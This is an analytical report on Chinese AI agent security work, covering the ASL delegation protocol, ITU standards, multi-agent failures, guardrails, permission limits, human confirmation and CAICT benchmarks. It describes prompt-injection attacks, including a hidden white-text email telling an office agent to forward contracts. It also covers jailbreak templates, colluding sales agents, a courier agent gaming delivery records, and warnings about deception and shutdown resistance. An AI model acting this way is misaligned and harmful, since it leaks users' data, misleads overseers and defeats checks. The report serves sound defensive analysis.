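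ASL's authorisation rule lets an agent pass on only permissions it has, so permissions can shrink but not grow with each delegation. Let P₀ be everything Chen allows her assistant to do, P₁ what the assistant allows the sales agent to do on her behalf, and P₂ what the sales agent passes on to the courier's agent. The rule requires P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂, which means that each set of permissions contains the next.

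This rule alone does not limit total spending. If the assistant lets two shops each charge up to 300 yuan, each permission is within Chen's limit, but together the shops could take 600 yuan. The system has to divide the budget between them or deduct the first charge before allowing the second. AntTech says that ASL prevents agents from accumulating excessive powers, but it doesn't explain how the protocol would handle a shared budget.

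ASL also keeps the user's original request unchanged as it passes between agents, and each action produces a receipt that others can verify. If the shop charged Chen 340 yuan, she could show that she had set a limit of 300. AntTech calls this property "semantic consistency", but keeping the words unchanged doesn't ensure that agents interpret them the same way. A sales agent might meet every condition Chen stated and still choose a poor cooker for 299 yuan because it brings the shop the highest commission.

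A request can also become outdated. CAICT says that ASL supports scheduled tasks, so Chen could ask her assistant to buy a cooker when the price drops below 300 yuan. If her mother gives her one two weeks later, the request is still genuine and unaltered, but Chen no longer wants the cooker. For such tasks, the assistant should ask her again before buying or let the permission expire.

AntTech illustrates ASL with an easier case: a person wearing smart glasses says "pay my parking fee". The recipient and amount are more or less fixed, so the agents have little to interpret. ASL handles connection and authorisation, while a second protocol, ACT, provides trust in the commercial transaction. Parking is a sensible place to start, but success there would not prove that agents can safely choose goods or negotiate prices.

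ASL deals with real weaknesses, but its effectiveness is still uncertain because neither CAICT nor AntTech gives results from attacks on it. Companies also do not yet have a common way to compare it with the alternatives, though CAICT plans to promote indicators for evaluating such protocols.

### The proposed international standard

On 14 November 2025, Ant Group, CAICT and China Telecom proposed an ITU work item to develop security requirements for systems in which several agents work together on users' devices (ITU, *Proposed new work item on X.sr-taimas*, 2025).

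The ITU's security study group accepted the proposal at its meeting in Geneva from 3 to 11 December. This allowed drafting to begin but did not make the text an international standard. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025) lists it among 55 new work items, separately from the standards approved at the meeting. Members had proposed 65 items, so acceptance was normal and is only weak evidence of the proposal's quality. China accounted for 84.5 of the meeting's 221 written contributions, or 38%, presumably because shared papers were counted in fractions.

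The work was still under way six months later. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), dated 26 June, lists 25 work items on agents, including X.sr-taimas. The study group had added 17 of them that month and approved none. The most advanced was a general text on the security of AI systems. A company can follow the drafts, but it cannot yet claim to meet an ITU standard for groups of agents on devices.

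Other items on the list cover related problems. One concerns how an agent calls on tools or other agents, and another concerns the weaknesses of OpenClaw. A third deals with emergent and misaligned behaviour in systems of one or more agents. This third item is separate from CAICT's and will lead to a technical report, while CAICT's will set requirements.

A different ITU group is working on a standard for connecting agents. ITU's *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* describes a draft that Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE support, and the target date for the standard is December 2027. Companies are already connecting agents, so many products will probably be in use before either standard is ready.

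On 9 July 2026, ITU (2026) announced a further group on trust and identity for people and agents. In the group's terms of reference, the ITU asks who or what an agent is, and also whether, and under what conditions, others should trust it to act. It wants continuous evaluation of the agent's behaviour as well as its credentials. This idea of trust is broader than the one behind most of ASL's checks, and it covers cases in which every agent is genuine.

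### When genuine agents fail together

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, published a fuller classification in February 2025. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm one another or third parties in pursuing them. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not.

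Hammond and colleagues also describe seven factors that can lead to these failures. Most of ASL addresses one of them, security. ASL could also help with another, the difficulty of making commitments that other agents can trust, because it records what each agent agreed to do. It would help less with network effects, by which a fault or a harmful idea spreads from agent to agent.

Miscoordination can happen without an attacker. If Chen's husband asks his own assistant for a rice cooker on the same afternoon, both purchases can pass all four checks, and the family will still have one more cooker than it needs. Better credentials would not prevent this, because the two assistants need a shared plan.

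The same problem can be more serious when thousands of people delegate the same task. Global Times, introducing a panel that included Wu Tongning of CAICT, describes a promotion in February 2026 in which people could ask the Qwen assistant to order milk tea. It was so popular that the servers crashed for a time. The crash was caused by high demand, not a failure of cooperation between agents, but agents could easily cause similar surges without any promotion. If thousands of assistants watch the same price and buy as soon as it falls, a shop may receive all their orders within a second.

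Agents can come into conflict through ordinary competition. A shopping assistant might reserve cookers at six shops while it compares them, so that its user doesn't miss a bargain. If many assistants do this, shops appear to be sold out while the goods are still in their warehouses. Every reservation is validly authorised, so the shops would have to change the incentives, for instance by charging a small deposit or limiting how long an agent can hold an item.

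Collusion is harder to detect. Sales agents at three shops may each learn that a price cut brings an immediate cut from the other two, and that all three earn more if they stay at 299 yuan. They can learn this without exchanging messages, so a protocol that secures messages has nothing to inspect. If they do discuss prices, a secure connection protects their conversation just as it protects Chen's order. Receipts could help a regulator afterwards, but only if the agents recorded the relevant exchanges and the regulator could access those records.

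Faults could also spread through the trusted memory sharing that Terminal Agent Security 2025 includes among its defences. For example, a courier company's agent might learn that it scores better if it marks parcels as delivered before they arrive, and save this trick in a memory it shares with the company's other agents. Those agents can verify that the note came from one of the company's agents and hasn't been changed, and then start doing the same. The company therefore also has to check whether the advice is good. If it finds a false delivery record, it has to remove the note from the shared memory as well as correct the record.

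### Problems that nobody checks

A group of agents could also miss a problem because each one leaves it to another, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. This could happen with Chen's purchase if the manufacturer had recalled the cooker because it might catch fire. Her assistant leaves product safety to the shop, the sales agent relies on the supplier, and the courier's agent checks only the address. ASL would give Chen a detailed record of who handled the order, but none of these agents had the job of checking for a recall.

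More conversation among the agents would not necessarily help, because each could still assume that another had checked for recalls. When the agents belong to different companies, no single coordinator has authority over all of them, so somebody has to assign the check in advance. Developers could use ASL for this. Chen's authorisation could name the agent that must check for recalls, and the payment could wait until that agent confirmed the result. The receipt would then show whether the agent had done the check, which is more useful than a list of participants. The named agent could still make a mistake, so the shop should also block recalled models in its ordinary sales software when the goods can start a fire.

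## Which safeguards do the reports recommend to companies?

CAICT's December 2024 report gives companies a procedure for prioritizing AI risks. Its 2026 safety report adds a long list of measures for developing, deploying and using AI. For agents, the main ones are guardrails, limited permissions, human confirmation of important actions, and identity checks. The advice is sensible, but CAICT rarely shows how well a measure works or says how strict it should be. Limits on permissions are the most dependable measure for agents, because they still apply after an attacker has manipulated the model.

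### The 2024 procedure

Under the four-part procedure, a company builds the capacity to govern AI, identifies risks, assesses them and responds. To build capacity, it appoints a risk team under a senior leader, with specialists in law and security, and trains other staff. It also vets its suppliers of data, software and hardware, and agrees with them who is responsible for what. It then looks for risks in the AI system and in the ways people will use it.

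In the assessment, the company estimates how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do. CAICT wants the estimate to include legal penalties, lost reputation and effects on society as well as direct financial losses. Suppose a shop's AI assistant has a 10% chance each year of paying out 200,000 yuan in mistaken refunds. The expected loss is 20,000 yuan a year. A 1% chance of losing 2 million yuan has the same expected loss, but losing that much could bankrupt a small shop.

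The company needs to know how much risk is acceptable. According to CAICT, this depends on the company's resources and technical ability, the setting, the law and social ethics. The company compares each risk's severity with the acceptable level to set that risk's priority.

| Severity compared with what is acceptable | Priority | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Far higher | High | A dedicated team and budget |
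| About the same | Medium | Milder measures and monitoring |
| Far lower | Low | Milder measures and monitoring |

CAICT does not say where to put a risk that is somewhat higher than acceptable. A cautious company would treat it as high priority.

The company then chooses among four responses, weighing costs against benefits. If a high-priority risk would have a large effect and the company cannot reduce it soon, the company should avoid the risk by postponing or cancelling the system. It should reduce a risk when cheap measures would make the harm less likely or less serious. It can share a risk by buying insurance if the risk could cost a lot of money but do little harm to society. It can accept a low-priority risk and keep monitoring it.

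The shop could cap automatic refunds at 200 yuan to reduce its risk, insure itself against larger losses, and accept an occasional mistaken voucher. But if strangers could trick the assistant into revealing customers' addresses and nobody knew how to prevent it, the shop should postpone the launch. Insurance would compensate the shop for a leak but would not protect its customers.

After taking these measures, the company estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the acceptable level again to decide whether the system can be used in that setting. CAICT reasonably argues that removing every risk is impossible and not worth attempting. However, the company largely sets the acceptable level itself and may adjust it, so a company in a hurry to launch could raise that level instead of lowering the risk. This would be harder if the company had to write down the level, and the reasons for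 it, before testing.

### The 2025 framework

The safety report has a framework that CAICT calls "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development, deployment and use of an AI system.

| Stage | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Set red lines and risk limits; assess effects at the start and risks after major changes | Screen and clean data; fine-tune for safety; test the model |
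| Deployment | Choose where to run the model; test settings, added data and guardrails before launch | Restrict network access; scan frameworks; audit code; add guardrails |
| Use | Build risk checks into daily work; complete the required filings | Control access; check identities; label AI content; monitor for incidents |

Dividing safeguards into management and technology is useful because each can fail without the other. A rule that staff must not give an agent payroll files achieves little if the software allows it, and a technical block needs someone to keep it up to date.

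CAICT recommends that during development companies reject data from illegal or unethical sources, clean the rest and supervise the people who label it. For cleaning, it cites a method from the Harbin Institute of Technology that it says removes outliers, duplicates and badly formatted records, but the paper's title shows that it is about noise in images. The method may give a vision model clearer pictures, but it would not find duplicate records in a database.

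CAICT recommends three methods of safety fine-tuning, which is further training to make a model's answers safer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In direct preference optimisation, developers pair a safe answer with an unsafe one and train the model to prefer the safe one. In group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a second model scores them. If four answers score 9, 5, 3 and 3, the average is 5, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely.

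The third method depends heavily on the scores. If the scoring model rewards every refusal, the trained model will learn to refuse harmless requests too. Agent developers also need training examples that involve actions, because a model that has learned not to write threats may still follow an instruction hidden in a document, as the Gray Swan competition showed.

Most of the deployment measures are ordinary computer security, such as installing patches, closing unused ports, encrypting data and using packaged software only from trusted sources. A hospital that followed this advice would probably have found Ollama's open port. CAICT also recommends checking the code around the model. It cites the Chinese AI company iFlytek, which audits its training platform and model interfaces for flaws such as missing authorisation. Tencent's scanner, AI Infra Guard, recognises 30 AI components and checks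 them for vulnerabilities. A scanner that relies on known flaws would miss new ones, such as those 360 and Tsinghua found in agent frameworks, so companies also need their own audits.

The reports recommend access controls that limit what each person can learn from a system once it is in use. CAICT's own question-answering system, for instance, draws only on documents that the user has permission to read. The reports also recommend that AI-generated images and videos carry visible labels for viewers and hidden watermarks that help investigators trace misuse. CAICT admits that platforms often strip or damage information about a file's origin when they compress or edit the file.

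CAICT also recommends that companies monitor how long people talk to a chatbot and how emotionally involved they become, and change the chatbot's behaviour for users who seem dependent. This could help a lonely teenager, but the company would have to analyse very private conversations. CAICT does not discuss that conflict here.

### Guardrails and permissions

CAICT recommends guardrails at three levels. The first blocks sensitive keywords. It is fast and needs little computing power, but it can block a history student's question about bombs and miss a dangerous request phrased in unusual words. The second examines meaning. CAICT's example is a method from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that trains a model to consider whether a request has a harmful purpose before answering. CAICT places Microsoft's Prompt Shields at the keyword level, but the tool fits better at the second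 level because it detects prompt injection, which need not contain suspicious words.

The third level controls an agent's permissions. CAICT's example is ChatGPT agent, which can operate a remote browser, run code and read connected sources such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). CAICT describes two of the agent's controls. When the agent is using an email or bank account, Watch Mode pauses it if the user leaves or does nothing for a long time. The agent must also ask the user to confirm important actions that affect the outside world.

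Both controls supervise the agent without reducing its permissions. With Watch Mode on, the agent can still read every email while the user is present. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions it needs for its task, so an agent whose task is to draft replies would not be allowed to send them. In the safety report, CAICT names this principle only in its advice on cloud operating systems.

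In their report on government agents, CAICT and Peking University recommend making a gateway based on MCP the only trusted entrance to outside tools and data. The gateway keeps a register of tools, checks whether the agent is allowed to make each call, and records the call. If a misled model requests a forbidden file, the gateway blocks the request. This works only if the agent has no other route to the file. An agent that can run commands on the server may be able to bypass the gateway.

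A later guide, the *OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide* (AIIA, 2026), applies least privilege to agents in much more detail. It covers OpenClaw and similar agents and was released on 10 April (GMT8 Press, 2026). CAICT is listed first among its authors, which include Tencent Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The guide recommends lists of approved tools, interfaces and plugins, with high-risk tools switched off by default. If people with different levels of trust share an agent, the provider should separate their gateways, keys and working environments, because an intern might otherwise be able to use a tool meant only for the finance director.

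Individuals can get some of this separation more simply. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026) reports official advice to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one. The agent then cannot read family photographs on the owner's main computer. But if the owner logs into her email on the dedicated device, she exposes her email to the agent.

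American AI companies also consider permissions central to agent security. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the design of an agent's memory, tool permissions and delegation can contain a vulnerability or make it worse.

### How well do the guardrails work?

CAICT gives no test results for ChatGPT agent's controls, although some were available. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports how often the product resisted attacks before and after OpenAI improved it.

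| Aim of the attack | Resisted before | Resisted after |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent follow irrelevant instructions | 82% | 95% |
| Leak data already in its context | 75% | 78% |
| Actively seek out data and leak it | 58% | 67% |

The agent improved least against leaks of data it already had, and a third of the attacks meant to make it seek out data still succeeded. Data theft is more serious for most offices than an irrelevant instruction. The figures seem to measure the agent's own resistance, so an attentive user might have stopped some of the remaining attacks when the agent asked for confirmation.

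How well guardrails work also depends on how a company combines them. VentureBeat describes a monitoring system in which a fast filter catches 96% of suspicious content and passes it to a slower model, which catches 84% of real threats. If the second figure applies to what the first filter passes on, the two together catch about 81% (0.96 × 0.84). This arrangement reduces false alarms but misses more threats than either would alone. If either could block an action by itself, the company would miss fewer threats but interrupt more legitimate work. CAICT does not say which arrangement it prefers for its three levels.

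### Human confirmation

For OpenClaw and similar agents, AIIA wants people to confirm transfers of money, changes to important files and the sending of sensitive data outside the organisation. The company should list its high-risk actions, name who can approve them, and decide how long each approval lasts. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an earlier browser agent, gives two good reasons for asking people to confirm important actions: websites can mislead the model, and the model can make mistakes that are hard to reverse.

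CAICT and Peking University also recommend human review of high-risk government work, but in the same report they warn that agents work too quickly and on too large a scale for traditional manual review to be realistic. The recommendation can still work if people review only a small share of cases. If an agent handles 2,000 applications a day and each takes a minute to check, reviewing them all takes more than 33 hours, a day's work for at least four officials. Reviewing the riskiest 5% takes less than two hours.

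If the agent chooses which cases an official sees, it can mistake a dangerous case for a routine one, and no official will review it. Fixed rules are a safer way to choose. For example, a rule could send every refusal of a disability benefit to an official.

CAICT and Peking University also worry about officials who sign without thinking. They want officials' performance assessments to cover the quality of their reviews. A department could measure this by occasionally inserting an application with a known mistake and recording whether the reviewer finds it.

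Some checks can run without a person. In the safety report's chapter on individual industries, CAICT describes mine dispatch systems that check a model's decisions against built-in safety rules. Such a rule could keep vehicles out of a tunnel where sensors detect people, even if the dispatch agents try to send them in. The rule works as fast as the agents do, but it protects only against dangers that engineers anticipated.

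### Identity checks and effects on other apps

CAICT recommends identity checks for both users and agents. Its example for agents is a Scalekit product that checks who is connecting to an MCP server and secures the agent's actions in outside tools. Both protections are needed because an agent might be allowed to connect to a company's calendar server but not to change the chief executive's appointments.

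Websites also need a way to recognise agents. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the product attaches digital signatures to its requests, while the label identifying its browser can look like ordinary Chrome's. The signature is much more reliable than the label, which anyone can copy, because producing it requires a secret key. A shop could use the signature to let agents check prices but require a person to place large orders.

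The same information would help a company assess an agent's effects on users and other apps. CAICT wants companies to keep updating this assessment as the product changes, but gives no indicators for it. A company could count how many private messages its agent opened without needing them, and how many of its requests to other apps carried a valid signature. It could then tell whether a new version was more intrusive than the last, although it could not use these counts to decide whose interests should come first.

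### A hidden instruction in an email

Zhao works in purchasing at a machinery maker. Every morning, she asks her office agent to summarise her inbox. The agent can also open shared folders and send messages. One day, an email that appears to come from a supplier contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the agent to forward this year's contracts to an outside address.

Zhao's agent is an attractive target because it works with its user's access. The same is true of the browser agent in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

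A keyword filter would probably let the email through, because "contract" and "forward" are ordinary words in a purchasing department. A filter that examines meaning is more likely to detect that the hidden line gives orders to an agent. But the attacker could write openly, "Please send us this year's contracts so that we can update our records", a request that a real supplier might also make. Checking Zhao's own request for harmful intent would not help, since she only wanted a summary.

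If the email gets past the filters, the agent's training may still lead it to ignore the instruction. If the agent obeys, the attack fails unless the agent can open the contracts. But Zhao may have given it access to the contracts folder months ago to compare prices and forgotten to remove the permission. AIIA advises companies to review permissions every month or quarter, which would limit how long such a mistake lasts. Even an agent limited to the inbox may find some contracts attached to emails it has to read for its summary.

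Next, the agent tries to send the files. A gateway that lets it send only to approved addresses could block the attacker's. This would not work if the attacker had taken over a real supplier's account. An identity check on the agent would not help either, because the agent really is Zhao's.

Zhao might then have to confirm the message. If the request reads only "Send documents to supplier?", she may approve it on her way to a meeting. She is much more likely to stop it if she sees the full address and the names of 14 contracts. The software should take these details directly from the tool call, because a misled model might describe the message as a routine reply. Watch Mode would add little, since Zhao is at her desk.

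If she approves it, a monitoring system could raise an alarm when so many contracts leave at once, and an administrator could disable the agent and its keys. The first files would already have leaked, but the log would show which contracts leaked and which email caused it.

Several imperfect measures are better than one, but an attacker can still get past them by trying repeatedly. Suppose the agent obeys a third of such emails, in line with the results for ChatGPT agent, and Zhao approves one in ten of the resulting messages by mistake. Each email then has about a 3.3% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49%. In practice, Zhao might become suspicious after the first few, or the attacker might learn from them.

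A rule that the agent can never send files outside the company doesn't weaken with each attempt. It would be less convenient for Zhao, because she would have to send drawings to suppliers herself. For a company with valuable contracts, the added protection seems worth that inconvenience.

### Evidence and thresholds

CAICT illustrates many of its measures with a commercial product and briefly describes what it does. It gives no test results for Scalekit's identity checks or for the access control and monitoring tools it cites. Readers in mainland China cannot simply adopt ChatGPT agent's controls, because OpenAI does not offer its services there. They would need a domestic product or their own version, and CAICT does not explain how to build one.

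The figures CAICT does give can be hard to interpret. It says a deepfake detector from Ant Group's technology business was more than 98% accurate on several test datasets, but the share of its alarms that are false also depends on how common fakes are. If one video call in 1,000 is fake and the detector is wrong 2% of the time on both real and fake calls, then in 100,000 calls it would catch 98 of the 100 fakes and raise 1,998 false alarms. About 95% of its alarms would be wrong. A bank would need to know this before letting the detector block customers automatically.

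The safety report also has few numerical limits, and one of its clearest rules for releasing a model is out of date. CAICT says that the second version of OpenAI's safety framework has four risk areas and four levels, and lets OpenAI release only models with medium risk or below. But that version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three main areas. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now uses two thresholds, High and Critical, and handles persuasion outside the framework. The medium-risk rule comes from the earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

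CAICT has reasonable arguments for leaving many limits unspecified. It says that risks such as hallucination and bias are hard to measure in a standard way, that results depend on the setting, and that models change quickly. In the 2024 report, CAICT adds that a low-priority risk can become a high one as circumstances change. A single limit for all agents would be clumsy. Requiring confirmation for every payment above 500 yuan might protect a pensioner but would constantly interrupt a factory's purchasing department.

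These arguments justify letting companies set different limits, but not letting them go without one. CAICT could ask each company to set its own figure before launch, record who approved it and explain any later change. The company could still respond to new risks, and its managers would find it harder to excuse a bad result.

AIIA's 2026 guide goes some way towards this. It sets a minimum of six months for keeping important logs, but lets each company choose the thresholds for alarms about unusual tool calls or data transfers. Some of its other checks need no threshold. For example, when a company stops using an agent, it should cancel the agent's keys and then try one to make sure the system rejects it.

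## How does CAICT test models and agents, and what have companies promised?

CAICT tests AI models mainly through the AI Safety Benchmark, which it has run with the AIIA since April 2024. It publishes results regularly but seldom says which model got which score. Its 2026 report on company agents lists things to test but gives no safety scores. Companies that signed the AIIA's safety commitments have described some of their precautions, but CAICT still treats outside checks on those descriptions as future work.

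### What the benchmark contains

More than 30 companies, research institutes and universities joined CAICT in launching the benchmark. CAICT says in its 2026 safety report that the benchmark contains more than a million test items and covers over 30 types of risk under three headings: the red lines of legal compliance, data security and social ethics. A test item is an input, such as a question or a picture, that might draw a harmful response. Testers can also disguise a harmful request with an attack such as prompt injection.

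CAICT counts more than 20 attack methods in the safety report and more than 80 attack templates in the industry report. Both figures can be right, because one method can have several templates. For example, a role-playing attack might ask the model to answer as a villain in a novel or as a retired chemist.

The million items may cover far fewer than a million different dangers, because many could be the same request put into different templates. Applying 80 templates to 12,500 basic requests would produce a million items. This repetition is still useful, since a model may refuse a request in one template and comply with it in another.

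The first round, in April 2024, covered more than forbidden content. It included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. These items could show whether a model expresses a wish for power or hostility to people. They are weaker evidence of what it would do, because a model that writes about seizing power may only be imitating science fiction.

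### Who judges the answers?

CAICT does not explain in either report who decides whether an answer is harmful, or how those decisions are combined into a score. Judges could disagree even about answers to simple questions. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a model might name bleach and ammonia and warn against combining them. One judge could consider this good safety advice, while another might see it as instructions for making poisonous gas.

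People could not realistically judge the whole collection. At 30 seconds each, a million answers from one model would take one person more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of work. CAICT presumably uses a sample, software or both. It warns in the industry report that models used to judge other models' answers are still biased, so readers need to know how far CAICT's own scores depend on such models.

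MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains the scoring of AILuminate, a rival benchmark that CAICT cites. Specialised models flag answers that break a written standard, and the share of flagged answers determines a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". The grades are generally relative to the results of two small open models, so "Good" means that a model is competitive with other products, but not necessarily that it is safe enough for every use.

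In 2025 CAICT reorganised its benchmark into version 2.0, which has five areas: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. The safety report's text names these areas but doesn't define them. "Content" presumably covers harmful answers, and "protection" resistance to attacks. "Scenario" may cover tests like those in the industry report, which assess a model's hallucinations and the harm they could do in a particular use, and then assign a risk level.

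It is harder to guess what "frontier" includes. CAICT warns elsewhere in the safety report about deception and resistance to shutdown, but does not say whether version 2.0 tests for either.

### Tests of models that write code

CAICT says that for its code test, testers turn pieces of code from real open-source projects into risky samples and use attack techniques to write malicious instructions. The test has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 kinds of attack. That makes 1,638 possible combinations, with about nine items for each if the items are spread evenly.

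A test item might show the model the login code of a web shop and ask it to add a password that always works, supposedly for maintenance. A safe model would refuse to write this back door. But a model could refuse every such request and still write insecure code when an honest programmer asks for a login page. A company that uses AI to write software needs to test for both problems.

CAICT released safety ratings for 15 models in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which describes them as assessments of coding models. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

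Most of the results that CAICT reports are anonymous. Eleven of the 15 models had medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 came from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must be among the eleven. The results don't identify which five or more these are, so a bank cannot use them to choose the safer of two Qwen models.

CAICT did not publicly attribute scores to companies in its earlier rounds of testing either. In the last quarter of 2024, it tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against attacks. It disclosed that DeepSeek-VL-Chat was one of the models.

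The results are also easy to miss. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI and follows CAICT closely, concluded in 2025 that the benchmark had narrowed and was concentrating on hallucination. He later found the code results and corrected himself. A purchasing manager will probably overlook them too.

CAICT sometimes names the model it tests. A CAICT research report from November 2025, summarised by ChinAI, describes a test of DeepSeek's R1 conducted with Ant Group. In 6% of cases, R1's written reasoning involved sensitive categories, which CAICT calls a new type of content risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this material, even if users can read the reasoning.

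The same report says that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, which means the rate tripled. Without the starting rate, a company cannot tell how serious this is, because the rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

It also covers a weakness that a content test could miss. Researchers at Peking University found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" made R1 reason without stopping. Random characters could have the same effect. The phrase contains nothing harmful, but an attacker could use it to run up a company's computing bill or slow the service for other users.

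### Safety tests for agents

In its report on company agents, written with 360, CAICT recommends four kinds of test.

| Test | What the company checks | Measures and precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the agent understands a request and completes it | Accuracy and success rate; a second component that checks the work; compulsory sources; human help when information is missing |
| Performance | Whether it can serve many users at once | Response time and the number of requests handled |
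| Stress | Whether it survives far more work than expected | Use of processors and memory; limits on steps and time |
| Security | Whether data stays separate, permissions hold and injected instructions fail | Resistance to manipulated inputs; agreement with human values; audits of suppliers |

These are sensible things to test. A time limit, for example, would stop an agent whose model reasons endlessly. But CAICT does not say how many attacks the security test should include or how many the agent is allowed to fail. It gives no security results for any product. A box presented as an evaluation case describes the qualities a good agent should have but does not name or score one.

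An agent must resist many attacks before a test can show that its failure rate is low. If an agent that pays invoices resists all 100 hidden instructions in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because an agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 trials, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack it tried.

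The company should also count how many genuine invoices the agent pays correctly during the same test. An agent that refuses to open attachments would resist many hidden instructions but would be useless in an accounts department. If the company runs the task and security tests separately, it could turn on strict protections for the security test and relax them for the task test, and get two good scores even if no single version of the product could achieve both.

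CAICT recommends its evaluation framework to companies developing, choosing or accepting an agent. The framework covers the tools for building agents, the agents' general abilities and their use in more than ten industries. Security is one of its requirements, but most of the others concern usefulness, such as accurate answers, quick responses and easy connection to existing software. FangSheng, CAICT's other benchmark, also measures what agents can do. A buyer could therefore mistake a good overall result for evidence of safety.

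CAICT planned another round of safety tests for June and July 2026. Companies could register their products, and CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. One of the tests that ChinAI highlights covers the safety of AI phones. Another mentions agents, but CAICT lists it under the use of AI for security, so it probably measures how well agents automate a defender's work, not whether an office agent stays within its permissions.

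### What companies have promised

CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 and issued them through the AIIA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that DeepSeek and 16 other companies were among the first signatories, and that the text is very similar to the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit earlier in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories.

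The original commitments cover six areas. On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT presented an expanded version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and others. The security news site Secrss (2025) reposted CAICT's text in Chinese and English. The new version adds international cooperation and covers the misuse of advanced AI in more detail. The last column of the table suggests evidence that would help outsiders check each promise.

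| Area | Main promise | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Appoint a responsible leader and a team; set "realistic" limits for risk | The limits, and when the company set them |
| Model testing | Red-team models before releasing or updating them | Results, including failures |
| Data | Look for poisoned training data; encrypt business data and restrict access to it | An outside audit |
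| Infrastructure | Test systems regularly for weaknesses; prepare for emergencies | Dates of tests and repairs |
| Transparency | Publish a model's abilities, limits and possible risks | The published documents |
| Frontier research | Study advanced risks and possible misuse in dangerous fields | Published studies |
| International cooperation | Share experience; help people learn to use AI | A record of what the company shared |

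The promise to red-team models is valuable because it goes further than the law. According to ChinAI's account of an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red teaming. They depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reporting to the government.

However, the framework does not specify what a company must do if a model fails its test, and it includes no promise to delay a release until the company has fixed the fault. A firm could find a serious weakness while red-teaming a model and release it the next day without clearly breaking the testing commitment.

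The framework also never mentions agents. Its promise to manage risks throughout development and deployment is broad enough to include them, but the testing promise concerns models. A company might test a chatbot thoroughly and later let it send emails. The model would be the same, so the company could claim it had already done the required test, even though the product could now do much more damage.

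### What did the companies disclose?

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments. CAICT counts 43 practices, including the organisation of safety teams, plans for managing risk, minimum safety standards, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. The AIIA displays the disclosures on a website.

The 18 companies disclosed an average of about 2.4 practices each. If each had disclosed one in each of the six areas, the total would have been 108 rather than 43. CAICT describes the 43 as typical practices, so they may be only a selection. There were later 22 signatories, but the other four companies did not necessarily refuse to disclose anything, because some may have signed after July.

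Disclosure has some value even if nobody verifies it, because specific claims are easier to challenge than a general promise to act responsibly. A customer can ask to see the emergency plan a supplier has described, and employees can object if they know the plan does not exist.

A company can describe its testing truthfully even if the testing is weak. "We red-team every model before release" could mean six weeks by specialists or one afternoon with a list of old prompts. An outside checker could learn a lot from the dates of the test and the release, the number of attacks, and the changes that followed, and the company could still keep the details of dangerous attacks confidential.

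When CAICT presented the framework in July 2025, it said it would follow up with disclosure and testing. In the safety report six months later, it still described verification as something the industry could do in future, through tests, controlled trials and cooperation with third parties. These checks would establish whether the disclosures are true and whether the measures work.

CAICT cites the example of a pilot scheme in Singapore, in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested and audited within a common framework. The organisers published a report on shared problems and good practice. Such a scheme could suit CAICT because it would start with products in use rather than companies' descriptions of them.

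### Open models and reports of flaws

CAICT also launched the Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models at the 2025 conference. Its partners include the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, the British Standards Institution and Ant Group, according to City News Service. The initiative calls on AI developers worldwide to set safety standards, protect open-source infrastructure, encourage responsible use and cooperate across borders.

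Almost any developer could agree with these principles, but it is harder to decide what to do when someone finds a fault in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A company can fix a model on its own servers for all its users at once, but it cannot make others replace their copies. It therefore has more reason to test an open model before release, and it needs a reliable way to warn people about faults found later.

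The AI vulnerability database that CAICT is building could help with those warnings. CAICT wants to standardise how security companies and independent researchers report flaws, and how experts assess the value of their reports. It complains that information about flaws is scattered among companies, and that the industry has no common procedure for handling them from discovery to repair. The database addresses a real need, but CAICT does not say how many flaws it contains or how quickly developers must respond.

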